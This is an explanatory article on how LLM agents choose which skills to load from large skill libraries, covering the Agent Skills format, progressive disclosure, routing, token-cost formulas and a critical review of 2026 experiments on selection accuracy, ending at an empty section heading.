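# Selective skill activation and context-dependent task decomposition in LLM agents: benefits, failures and safety

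## What a skill library is and how an agent chooses from it

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task over many steps. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it the user's request, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This cycle repeats until the work ends. At each step, the model's only input is a body of text called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the results so far. The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text a little shorter than a word on average.

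A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that tells an agent how to do one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms or reviewing code. An agent's skill library is all the skills installed for it, whether or not they are in use. Skills exist because a general model may be good at working with spreadsheets but lack a particular finance team's rules for laying out its quarterly figures.

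Activating a skill means putting its full instructions into the context so that the agent follows them. Selective activation does this only for the skills that seem relevant to the task. The alternative is to load the full text of every skill from the start. A library of five skills needs little management, but with a few hundred, reading every instruction before every task becomes wasteful or impossible, so the system needs a way to choose which instructions enter the context.

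### How a skill differs from a tool

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a command that writes a file. The model supplies the arguments, and the software runs the function and returns a result. Activating a skill instead adds one or more pages of instructions to the context, which the model then follows, usually by calling tools.

A mail tool, for example, takes an address, a subject and an attachment, and confirms that the message was sent. A skill for mailing reports would tell the agent to look up the recipient in the staff directory, stop if two people share the name, and put a short summary above the attachment. The skill can do nothing without the tool, but the agent can still use the tool without the skill, if less tidily. *Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026) similarly compares skills to product manuals. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way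 to connect agents to outside software. An MCP server gives the agent essentially a list of tool names and descriptions, usually without the manual that skills provide.

The two also differ in form. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills with MCP and with ChatGPT Plugins, an extension system that OpenAI ran in 2023 and 2024. In both MCP and ChatGPT Plugins, a developer declares each operation and its parameters in a structured format, and the model fills in the values. A skill is written in free prose, so an office manager can set down a procedure without programming. The free prose also means that no mechanism checks whether the instructions stay within the skill's advertised purpose, even though an active skill has almost as much authority as the developer's own instructions.

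For a stricter definition there is Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that draws on 65 papers. They define a skill as four components together, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C is the applicability condition. Given what the agent currently observes and its goal, C returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not.
- π is the policy, which maps the observations and the history so far to the next action, or to a call on another skill.
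- T is the termination condition, which marks when the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- R is the interface: a name, the parameters that go in and the values that come out.

The policy can be prose, code, a trained controller or a mixture. Under this definition, a skill differs from a plan because it persists across sessions, while an agent makes a plan for one task and then discards it. A skill also differs from a memory of past events because it records how to act rather than what happened. A skill may well contain a prompt template, but the template itself is fixed text with no condition for when to use it.

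### What a skill consists of

Most current products use a format called Agent Skills, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in 2025. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover both what the skill does and when to use it. The mailing skill might begin like this:

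```
---
name: report-mailing
description: Sends finished reports and slides to colleagues by
  company email. Use when the user asks to email, send or share
  a document with a named person.
---
```

Everything below the header is the skill body, which contains the full instructions and can be laid out in any way. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. The project recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and its body below 5,000 tokens, and moving detailed material into separate files.

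This format is looser than the four-part definition. The description serves as C, in ordinary language, and the body serves as π. The header has no fields for when a skill has finished or for its inputs and outputs, so an author who wants to specify those has to do it in the body. An optional field lists tools that the skill may use without asking, but support for it varies between products. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified", and both descriptions are fair.

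### The three loading stages

Suppose a company's agent has 200 skills. This number is realistic, since Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills internally. A user asks the agent to analyse a spreadsheet of last quarter's sales, make slides from the results, and email the slides to a named manager.

Three skills are relevant to this task. Two could be Anthropic's ready-made Excel and PowerPoint skills, and the third is the company's own skill for mailing reports. The other 197 are distractor skills for this task, meaning they are installed but don't help with it.

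Loading starts before the user types anything. The harness scans the skill folders, takes the name and description from each header, and puts the whole list into the context. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its own models, gives a figure of about 100 tokens per skill. At this stage the model sees 200 short entries and none of the skills' instructions. Nobody judges relevance yet, although a person has already chosen which skills to install and can hide individual ones from the list.

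When a request arrives, the model compares it with the skill descriptions. Li and colleagues write this as a function r(q, m), where q is the request and m is a skill's name and description. The function equals 1 if the skill is applicable and 0 otherwise. The model determines this value by reading, without a separate program to compute it. If the Excel skill looks applicable, the model writes a command to read that skill's SKILL.md, the harness runs the command, and the body enters the context. In products where the model cannot read files itself, it gets the same text by calling a special activation tool with the skill's name. In both cases, the model then works from the body rather than the description.

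An agent uses a skill's supporting files only when the skill's body points to them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model reads only if the task involves a form. If the file is a script, the harness runs it and only the output reaches the context, so the model might receive "Validation passed" without having seen the code that printed it. In the sales task, the Excel skill could include a script that totals revenue by region, and the model would have to rely on those totals without seeing the calculation.

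Developers call this staged loading progressive disclosure. In the sales task it would run roughly as follows.

| Subtask | Active skill | Also read or run | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse the spreadsheet | Excel | Script that totals sales by region | Figures and a chart |
| Make the slides | PowerPoint | Company slide template | A slide file |
| Email the manager | Report-mailing | Staff directory and mail tool | A sent message |

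The other 197 skills stay inactive throughout and appear only as one entry each in the list. The agent could plausibly choose some of them by mistake. For example, Anthropic's description of its PDF skill mentions generating "reports", as does the description of its Excel skill, and a user who wants sales results in a presentable form is asking for something close to a report.

The list of skills takes up context, which matters more in a large library than in a small one. Anthropic's documentation says users can install many skills "without context penalty". That is nearly true of ten skills but less so of 200, whose descriptions at 100 tokens each take up 20,000 tokens. OpenAI limits the list for this reason. According to *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, the starting list can fill at most roughly 2% of the context, or 8,000 characters if the context size is unknown.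 With 200 skills, that 8,000-character limit leaves 40 characters for each skill's name, description and file path. To stay within the limit, Codex first shortens the descriptions. With a very large library, it may also drop some skills from the list and show a warning.

A model is very unlikely to choose a skill that is missing from its list, and it will choose badly among descriptions cut off after a few words. OpenAI therefore advises skill writers to put the main use and likely trigger words first. Missing text can be hard to notice. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, a developer named Crosley reports that five entries in the agent's context had names but no descriptions. No error message had appeared, and Crosley found the problem only by reading the context directly. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the cap that OpenAI documents.

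Once an agent activates a skill, the skill's body usually stays in the context. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for developers, covers how to bring a body into the context but has no step for removing it when its subtask ends. The project even advises developers to protect skill bodies when the harness trims old material from a long conversation, because an agent that loses its instructions halfway gets worse without any visible failure. When the agent in the example writes its email, the instructions for spreadsheets and slides are therefore probably still in its context. Selective activation keeps out the 197 unneeded skills, but it does not by itself keep the other three separate from each other.

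### Who makes the choice

In most products, the model chooses which skills to use. The guide for developers describes this as more common than keyword matching by the harness. A short instruction next to the list of skills guides the choice. In another post, Willison (2025) reproduces Codex's instruction, which calls the description "the primary trigger signal" and tells the model to ask a brief question if it is unsure whether a skill applies.

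This arrangement needs no extra components and can use the model's full understanding of the task. A capable model may connect a request to "get these numbers in front of the board" with the PowerPoint skill, even though the request contains none of the words in the skill's description. But the arrangement also depends on the model checking the available skills. Jones reports that a working group on combining skills with MCP found, in early experiments, that models often ignored the skills and called the tools directly, sometimes failing before they found the skill. An explicit instruction to read the skill first helped, though models followed it less reliably as the context grew.

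A router is a separate component that ranks the skills for a task and passes the top candidates to the agent, so that the model might choose among ten descriptions instead of 200. zerodep's *Agent Skills Runtime* documents a small open-source library with such a filter, which narrows the skills by their relevance to the query and lets the developer swap in a different selection method. However, a router could discard the right skill before it reaches the model. For example, the sales request combines three kinds of work in one sentence, and a router that scores descriptions against the whole sentence could select ten spreadsheet skills and no email skills.

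Some developers use "router" more broadly. Osmani's *Agent Skills* describes a small "meta-skill" as a router for a set of twenty skills, with instructions on which one suits the current task. The model still chooses the skill, but with better directions. Unlike a separate router, a meta-skill cannot hide a skill from the model entirely.

A planner avoids the difficulty with mixed requests by splitting the task before the agent selects a skill. The planner may be the same model that later selects the skills, or a different one. It splits the sales request into an analysis, a slide deck and an email. Each part is then a narrow query that probably matches one skill. However, the planner has to understand the task well enough to split it sensibly, often before it has opened the spreadsheet.

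A person can also fix the set in advance. With Anthropic's API, the developer names the available skills in the request. For the sales task, those would be the Excel and PowerPoint skills plus an uploaded mailing skill, and the other 197 would not appear in the list at all. The container in which these skills run has no network access, so the email would have to be sent through a separate tool. Fixing the set suits a task that recurs every Monday. It works less well for an assistant that takes any request, because the developer would have to foresee what users will ask.

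Users can also choose skills themselves when they make a request. In Codex, typing a dollar sign and a skill's name activates that skill, and an author can set a skill to start only this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has similar controls over whether the model or the user starts a skill. In Hermes, Nous Research's agent, a user can load up to five skills by putting their names at the start of a message, according to the developer's *Skills System*.

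These arrangements can be combined. A company might choose which 200 skills to install and reserve the mailing skill for explicit commands, because sent mail cannot be recalled. A router could then cut the rest to ten and leave the final choice to the model. If the agent uses the wrong skill, any of these steps could be at fault. An experiment that gives a model the right ten candidates and measures how well it picks tests only the last step.

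### Splitting a task

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, each with its own inputs, outputs and needed skills. The idea is much older than language models. Jiang and colleagues cite hierarchical task networks, a classical AI planning method in which rules break a task into smaller ones and specify when they apply. An LLM agent decomposes tasks less formally, and can do so at two different times.

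When the split is planned in advance, the agent or a planner writes down all the subtasks before any work begins. Hermes has a command that tells the agent to inspect the context if needed, then write an implementation plan instead of carrying out the task. For the sales request, the plan would list the three subtasks and could assign a skill to each. A person can read the plan and object to it. If the harness also makes the agent follow the plan, nothing in the spreadsheet can lead it to use a fourth skill.

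Alternatively, the agent can split the task as results come in. It might open the spreadsheet and find that one region's figures are missing, with a note that they are in a PDF on the shared drive. Reading that PDF is a subtask nobody could have planned from the request alone, and it needs a skill the original plan left inactive. The agent would also need an unplanned step if the staff directory listed two people with the manager's name. Under a fixed plan, it would present incomplete figures or guess the recipient, unless the plan included a point to stop and ask.

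The formal definitions differ on whether a skill's relevance can change during a task. For Li and colleagues, relevance depends on the user's request and the skill's description, which stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues let the applicability condition depend on what the agent currently observes, so a skill that did not apply at the start can apply after the agent opens a file. Products that leave activation to the model are closer to the second definition, since the list of descriptions stays in the context and the model can activate another skill at any step. This makes activation more flexible but less predictable, because whoever wrote the file has some influence over which skills the agent activates.

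If an agent works through three subtasks in one long conversation, all three skill bodies accumulate in the same context. To keep them apart, the harness can give each subtask to a subagent, a fresh model run that has its own context and returns only its result. The slide-making subagent would then receive the PowerPoint skill and the figures it needs, but not the Excel instructions or the raw spreadsheet. This works only if those figures include everything the slides require, so designers of such systems specify inputs and outputs for each subagent. The developers' guide describes subagents as an advanced option that only some products support.

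### From Voyager to a shared format

Jiang and colleagues trace reusable procedures in AI to ACT-R and Soar, computer models of human cognition that store knowledge of how to do things separately, and to reinforcement learning research in which an agent chooses among ready-made courses of action. Libraries that LLM agents search using language appeared in 2023. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, attempted increasingly difficult tasks and added each program that succeeded at a new task to its library as a skill. It stored each program with a written description and retrieved the closest matches when given a new task. HuggingGPT, from the same year, used a language model to split a request into subtasks and assign each one to a specialised AI model, based on written descriptions of what the models could do. Its library held tools more than skills in the sense used here,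 because the models returned results rather than giving the agent procedures to follow, but it already combined planning with selection by description.

Anthropic launched Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. GitHub (2025) announced support in Copilot, its coding assistant, the same day, and by 20 December, as Willison noted at the time, OpenAI had added skills to the Codex documentation. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports more than 70 products that support the format, a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. In the foundation's announcement, Jones attributes the million to a single public registry, skills.sh, which reached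 that number in seven months. These counts of listings and downloads do not show how many of the skills are used or how many are good.

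## Formal models of what a growing library costs

A larger library takes up more of the context, which can be measured by counting tokens. It also gives the agent more chances to choose badly. This second effect depends on how agents choose and how much harm a bad choice does, and two papers from 2026 try to quantify it.

### Counting tokens

Suppose a library has N skills, each with a description of d tokens and a body of b tokens, and a task needs k of them. Activating a skill may take an extra call to the model, which costs the equivalent of c tokens. The two ways of loading then cost:

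- Loading everything: N(d + b)
- Selective activation: Nd + k(b + c)

Suppose N = 200, d = 100, b = 2,000, k = 2 and c = 0. The first two numbers match the earlier example of a company library, and the other three are assumptions. Loading everything takes 200 × 2,100 = 420,000 tokens. Selective activation takes 24,000, of which 20,000 are for the descriptions and 4,000 for two bodies. Because descriptions make up most of that total, halving every description would save 10,000 tokens, while halving every body would save only 2,000.

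Both formulas contain Nd, so the token totals are equal when k(b + c) = Nb. If extra calls add no tokens, this happens only when a task needs every skill in the library. Extra calls usually add tokens, though, because the harness has to send the whole context again. With 20,000 tokens of descriptions in the context, c is at least 20,000. The two-skill task then uses 64,000 tokens, still far below 420,000, and selective activation uses fewer tokens for up to 18 activated skills.

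By contrast, the bodies of a five-skill library take up only 10,000 tokens. If a task needs two of the skills, loading all five uses fewer tokens once an extra call uses more than 3,000, which a system prompt and a short conversation can easily reach.

The formulas don't account for the harness resending the context at every step of the task. If the agent makes 30 calls, the model reads 12.6 million tokens of skill text with every skill loaded, compared with at most 720,000 with two skills activated. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this effect in *Lost in Implicit Routing* by adding irrelevant skills to agents' libraries. With 1,000 added skills, the average input per run rose from 485,000 tokens to 1,952,000. Reading the list once takes about 36,000 tokens, so the increase equals roughly 41 readings.

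Active skill bodies increase token use in the same way. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) reports 46 cases in which an agent with a skill took much the same steps as a reference run but used more tokens because skill text stayed in its context. The skill's body caused the increase in 43 cases and supplementary files in the other three.

Prompt caching lowers the price of resending context. The provider stores its processing of the start of the context and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, thirty calls would cost as much as 1.6 million full-price tokens with everything loaded, and as much as 94,000 with two skills active from the start. Activating only two skills then saves less in absolute terms, but the ratio between the two costs is the same as without caching.

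Caching also gives developers a reason to leave a finished skill's body in the context, because removing it changes the text and the provider must reprocess everything after that point. Cached tokens still count toward the context limit, so a model with a 200,000-token limit cannot hold 420,000 tokens of skills.

### Splitting a drop in pass rate

The token formulas assume that the agent picks the right k skills. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, estimate what happens when it doesn't. They split the drop in pass rate that comes with a larger library into two effects. Skill shadowing is the loss caused by other skills drawing the agent away from the helpful ones. Context overhead is the loss caused by the longer context, even when the agent chooses correctly.

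Their derivation compares two libraries for the same task. The small library contains only skills known to help with the task, and the large one contains those skills plus distractors. Every run falls into one of three groups:

- o: the agent activates only helpful skills.
- n: the agent activates no skill.
- m: the agent activates at least one distractor, with or without a helpful skill.

Let s be the share of runs in a group and p the pass rate within that group, so that sₙ is the share of runs with no skill and pₙ is how often those runs pass. (Song and Wei use different letters.) A prime marks the small library. The overall pass rates are then:

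- Large library: P = sₒpₒ + sₙpₙ + sₘpₘ
- Small library: P′ = s′ₒp′ₒ + s′ₙp′ₙ

The small library has no m term because it contains no distractors. The drop is P′ − P. To split it, Song and Wei add and subtract the quantity s′ₒpₒ + s′ₙpₙ. This is the pass rate of an imaginary agent that chooses skills as it would from the small library but performs as it does with the large one. The drop then equals the sum of two parts:

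- Overhead = s′ₒ(p′ₒ − pₒ) + s′ₙ(p′ₙ − pₙ)
- Shadowing = (s′ₒpₒ + s′ₙpₙ) − (sₒpₒ + sₙpₙ + sₘpₘ)

The overhead formula holds the agent's choices fixed and lets its performance change, while the shadowing formula does the reverse. This split is arithmetically exact for any values.

Song and Wei used SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks with automatic checks and skills written for them. They ran two of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and kept the 38 task-model pairs in which each of the task's skills, tested alone, raised the pass rate by at least 4 percentage points. They ran each pair with only the helpful skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. The added skills were real ones that the benchmark provides for other tasks. The experiment took 2,545 runs.

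The table below gives the shares of runs for both models combined. The assumed pass rates are round numbers for a worked example, and the last column has the rates Song and Wei measured with the largest library.

| Group | Share, helpful skills only | Share, 202 skills | Assumed pass rate | Measured pass rate, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful skills (o) | 88.0% | 52.6% | 0.6 | 0.45 |
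| No skill (n) | 12.0% | 38.5% | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Other skills involved (m) | 0% | 8.9% | 0.2 | about 0.09 |

With the assumed rates, the first bracket of the shadowing formula is 0.880 × 0.6 + 0.120 × 0.3 = 0.564, and the second is 0.526 × 0.6 + 0.385 × 0.3 + 0.089 × 0.2 = 0.449. The loss from shadowing would be the difference, about 11.5 percentage points. With the measured rates, it would be about 13 points.

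Most of the loss from "shadowing" comes from agents that use no skill, although the name suggests that they use the wrong one. In the worked example, 26.5% of runs move from a helpful skill to no skill and lose 0.3 each, which contributes 0.080 to the loss. Another 8.9% move to a group with distractors and lose 0.4 each, which contributes 0.036.

The two models also failed differently. Haiku mostly stopped using skills, and the share of its runs that used none rose from 19.1% to 65.9%. Sonnet kept using them but activated a distractor in 14% of its runs at 202 skills.

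In one of the clearest cases of a wrong choice, the task was to count coins in a Super Mario video. The helpful skills cover video conversion, image editing and object counting, but the agent often chose a distractor called video-frame-extraction. Song and Wei list this and four other frequent mix-ups with a library of 202 skills, and the counts total 109 runs. That total is hard to reconcile with the 8.9% in the table, which is only 44 of 494 runs. Their measure of how often agents chose wrongly may therefore be less reliable than its reported precision would imply.

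Their estimates for both models together, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, are:

| Library size | Context overhead | Skill shadowing | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.22) | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) |
| 102 | 0.06 (−0.11 to 0.23) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) |
| 202 | 0.07 (−0.13 to 0.25) | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.27) |

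Song and Wei conclude that the main problem with a growing library is failed selection, not the longer context. The claim about selection is better supported than the claim about context.

### Is context overhead really small?

An interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no overhead, but at 202 skills they are also compatible with an overhead of 0.25, which is larger than the shadowing estimate. At 52 skills, the overhead estimate is twice the shadowing estimate. Song and Wei accept that overhead is probably real and that their sample may be too small to confirm it. In runs where the agent chose only helpful skills, the pass rate still fell, from 0.43 to 0.34 for Haiku and from 0.62 to 0.51 for Sonnet.

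They also derive an upper limit on overhead, which is the larger of the two differences in pass rate in its formula, provided that neither is negative. If this limit were low, it would show that overhead is small rather than just hard to detect. But they have to estimate the limit from the same runs, and at 202 skills its interval extends to 0.34.

Combining the two models makes overhead look even smaller. Overhead is 0.09 for Haiku and 0.11 for Sonnet, but 0.07 for the two combined, because Haiku so often stopped using skills. With the small library, the two models contribute similar numbers of correct-choice runs. With 202 skills, more than two thirds of those runs come from Sonnet, which passes more often, so the combined pass rate falls less than either model's own.

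Weighting the Haiku and Sonnet estimates by their number of pairs (21 and 17) gives an average overhead of about 0.10 and an average shadowing effect of about 0.11. The two effects are nearly equal on this calculation, although the intervals for the individual models are even wider.

The same distortion can occur between tasks. With the right skill, an agent might pass an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. With a small library it always activates the right skill, so its correct-choice runs pass 50% of the time. With a large library it still always activates the right skill for the easy task, but does so only half the time for the hard one. Its correct-choice runs now pass 60% of the time, even though it performs no better on either task, and this increase would hide a real overhead of ten points.

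Zhang (2026) warns in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate skills, that sorting runs by something that happened during the run can bias a comparison, even in a randomised experiment. Song and Wei's data contain a likely example. At 52 and 102 skills, Sonnet passed every run in which it used no skill, presumably because it skipped skills on tasks it could already do. The total drop of 0.21 avoids this bias because it compares all runs on the same tasks.

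The choice of "helpful" skills could introduce a different bias. Suppose a skill is useless and an agent passes a task half the time with or without it. With 14 runs in each condition, roughly the study's average per pair, the skill would still appear to help about 43% of the time by chance. In those cases, the measured pass rate with the skill would average about 0.59 rather than 0.5. If the same runs were then used as the baseline, harmless distractors would appear to lower the pass rate by nine percentage points. Fresh baseline runs would remove this bias, but Song and Wei do not report whether they used fresh runs or reused the original ones.

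Even if they reused the runs, this could not explain their main result, because an inflated baseline would add the same amount to the drop at every library size, and the measured drop grew from 0.08 to 0.21. Nearly all of the inflation would be in the overhead estimate, since the shadowing formula uses pass rates only from the large library. The true overhead could therefore be lower than the estimate, or it could be higher because of how the runs were combined.

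The 0.21 drop also covers only the pairs that passed the screening. Song and Wei kept 38 of the 176 possible pairings of two models with 88 tasks. An agent that misses a skill probably loses less on the other 138, so the average drop across the whole benchmark would likely be smaller.

The study also does not test what happens when an agent loads every skill in full. Compared with the small library, the large one adds at most 202 names and descriptions to the context, perhaps 20,000 tokens. The skill bodies could add hundreds of thousands more, so a small overhead from descriptions would be weak evidence of what happens when everything is loaded.

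Liu and colleagues separated length from content more directly, by changing the content of the skill list while keeping its length about the same. On ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills added, agents opened only 18.6% of the skills they needed. When meaningless placeholders of about the same length replaced the irrelevant entries, the figure rose to 63.9%, compared with 73.5% without any added skills. Most of the loss must therefore come from the meaning of the descriptions, which supports Song and Wei's account of shadowing. The test measured which skills agents opened, so it does not show whether a long list also makes agents worse at the task itself.

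### A model of selection capacity

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, models the choice of skill by itself. The paper, first released in January 2026, also compares several agents with one, but its formula concerns how accurately a single model picks a skill from a list:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ) − ε·I

N is again the number of skills. α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the capacity, meaning the library size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. I measures how similar the skills are, and ε sets how much that similarity lowers accuracy. The idea of a capacity comes from psychology. People cope well with a few options but much worse once the number exceeds their working memory.

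Li tested the formula with artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills, drawn from eight areas such as mathematics, coding and translation. The model received a list of skills and a request like "What is the sum of 23, 45, and 67?", and had to reply with the identifier of one skill. It could not answer that no skill applied, so the experiment leaves out the failure that caused most of the shadowing loss in Song and Wei's data.

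Li tested only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. Accuracy was above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Fitting the first part of the formula, without the similarity term, gave κ = 91.8 and γ = 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and κ = 83.5 and γ = 1.56 for GPT-4o. The larger model had a slightly lower capacity. Li suggests that this could be noise in the fit, or that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at telling many similar options apart.

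The fitted curve declines more gradually than Li's term "phase transition" implies, which describes accuracy staying stable up to a critical library size and then dropping sharply. With GPT-4o-mini's fitted values, accuracy is about 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200. The decline is steepest at around 42 skills, where each added skill lowers accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point. Accuracy falls from nine tenths of its maximum to one tenth as the library grows about 13-fold, from 26 skills to roughly 330. Li cautions that κ, the library size at which accuracy is half its maximum, does not mark where the decline begins, and recommends staying well below it.

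The curve fits the measurements closely, with an R² above 0.97, but a good fit to a smooth curve is not evidence of a sudden break. To show one, Li would have had to compare this formula with others, including one that has a break. Other experiments do not show a common threshold either. In Song and Wei's data, each doubling of the library from 52 skills onwards adds 0.06 or 0.07 to the drop. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1 to 30 skills and found most of the loss by ten skills, with little change after that. These results do not support treating 90 skills, or any other fixed number, as a safe limit.

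Some cited figures are also wrong. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) attributes to Li accuracies of 78% at 128 skills and 64% at 256. The current version of Li's paper includes no tests above 200 skills, and accuracy at 200 was already about 20%.

The effect of similar descriptions is more informative than the supposed threshold. When Li tested libraries of 5 to 20 clearly distinct skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly every time. Adding one similar competitor for each skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63. Since competitors also make the library larger, the fairest comparison keeps its size fixed. In a library of 20 skills, replacing half of them with competitors lowered accuracy by 18 to 30 points. With ten skills and two competitors for each, the larger model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

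In another test, Li put the skills' instructions into the list next to their descriptions. Instructions of about 30, 100 or 300 tokens gave much the same accuracy, even with 150 skills, where the longest version adds some 45,000 tokens. Li had expected longer instructions to reduce accuracy. Like the placeholder experiment by Liu and colleagues, this result suggests that similar descriptions interfere with skill selection more than length does.

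The size of the similarity effect is less certain, because some of the "errors" may have been harmless. Li's main text describes competitors that do something different, such as computing an average when the task asks for a sum. But the examples in the appendix include "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers" as competitors for "Calculate Sum". An agent that chose either would have got the right answer, but Li's measure would have counted the choice as an error.

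Li also tried routing by category, in which the model first picks a category and then a skill within it. The libraries had 12 to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms. In the largest, the model chose among 40 categories and then among three skills, so it read 43 entries rather than 120 but needed a second call. In libraries of 60 skills or more, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 83–85%. GPT-4o improved from about 63% to 72%.

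Part of the gain may come from the design of the test. If all three skills in a group can do the task, the model must partly guess which one Li marked as correct. In Li's example prompt, the expected skill comes first in its group. If every prompt used that order, a model that tends to pick the first suitable skill would have scored well.

The categories also matched the groups exactly, which is not guaranteed in a real library. If each of the two steps is right 95% of the time, the final choice is right only about 90% of the time. Each of Li's tasks had a single correct skill, so the result may not carry over to mixed requests like the earlier sales example.

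## Experiments that compare loading every skill with loading a few

Selective activation uses fewer tokens than loading every skill unless the library is small, but the saving is useful only if the agent works just as well. Testing this requires giving the same model the same library, once with every skill loaded and once with only a few. Researchers at Workday, a maker of HR and finance software, did this with whole skills, although on a very simple task. Other studies run similar experiments that compare agents with and without skills, shorten the skills, or keep a few instructions permanently in the context.

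### The same library loaded two ways

Workday's customers keep asking for new agent features, and writing another skill is often the easiest way to provide one, so the skill libraries grow. In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this growth under each way of loading skills.

The experiments used libraries of 5, 20, 50 and 100 skills and three small models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). Each skill's body contained a random code. Each task named an area of work, such as travel, and the agent had to reply with the name of the matching skill and its code. A model cannot guess a random code, so a correct answer shows that the right body was in the context and the model found the code there.

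With selective activation, the model first named one skill from the list of descriptions, then answered in another call with that skill's body in its context. The 24 tasks drew on five skills, and every other skill was a distractor. Zhang and colleagues ran each task with three random seeds, giving 72 runs for each combination of model, library size and loading method.

| Model | Skills | Tokens, all loaded | Tokens, selective | Success, all loaded | Success, selective |
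|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 1,648 | 1,215 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 20 | 6,057 | 1,943 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| | 50 | 14,871 | 3,481 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| | 100 | over the limit | 6,223 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 1,652 | 1,644 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 20 | 6,060 | 2,519 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| | 50 | 14,876 | 4,262 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | 100 | over the limit | 5,184 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5 | 1,652 | 973 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
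| | 20 | 6,061 | 1,553 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| | 50 | 14,875 | 2,719 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| | 100 | over the limit | 4,661 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Selective activation saves between 0.5% of tokens (Qwen3-8B with five skills) and 81.7% (Qwen3-14B with 50). Each extra skill adds about 294 tokens when every skill is loaded, compared with about 39, summed over all calls, when Qwen3-14B activates skills selectively.

Real skills tend to be longer than these. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured about 767,000 public skills and found that the median SKILL.md has roughly 1,200 tokens, four times the size of a whole Workday test skill. Loading every skill would therefore usually use more tokens than the table shows.

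The zeros at 100 skills occurred because every run with all the skills loaded exceeded the experiment's 32,000-token limit, so the model never got to choose. At 294 tokens each, 100 skills should need only about 29,600 tokens, which suggests that room reserved for the reply pushed the total over the limit. A model with a 200,000-token limit could easily hold this library, and the zeros don't show how well it would choose.

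The results at 20 and 50 skills are more informative. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B found the right code in 13% of runs with every skill loaded and in 72% with selective activation. The most common error was naming the wrong skill. Qwen3-14B handled easy and medium distractors, but the hardest still misled it.

A full context probably doesn't explain the drop, because success had already fallen sharply at 20 skills, when the text was only about 6,000 tokens. The result also conflicts with Li's finding that adding instructions of up to 300 tokens to a list of skills barely affected how well GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose. The Qwen models are smaller or older than today's leading models, which may explain part of the difference. But selective activation also gave them a separate call just for choosing a skill. With everything loaded, they had to choose a skill, find its code and format the answer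 in one call, and the Qwen3 models did so with their reasoning mode switched off. A third condition, with everything loaded and a separate call for choosing, would show how much of the gain comes from the extra call.

With 20 skills, the ranking reversed for Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in 68% of runs with every skill loaded but only 38% with selective activation. With selective activation, all three models did better with 100 skills than with 50. With every skill loaded, Qwen2.5-7B more than doubled its success rate when the library grew from 20 skills to 50. A larger library should not help, so the particular distractors probably mattered a great deal. Only five skills were relevant, so one confusing distractor could spoil about a fifth of the runs. The finding that all three models did better with selective activation at 50 skills is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

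Selective activation was also slower because of the extra call. With 50 skills, it raised Qwen3-8B's average time per task by 15%, from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds. The gap narrowed as libraries grew, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that selective activation could become the faster method if the context had room for more skills.

Finding a code is also much easier than doing a job. An agent might retrieve the travel skill and book the wrong dates, and the run would still count as a success. Each task needed exactly one skill, and no skill had scripts or reference files. The study is good evidence about cost and weaker evidence about choosing skills, and it did not test whether agents do better work.

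### What the right few skills add

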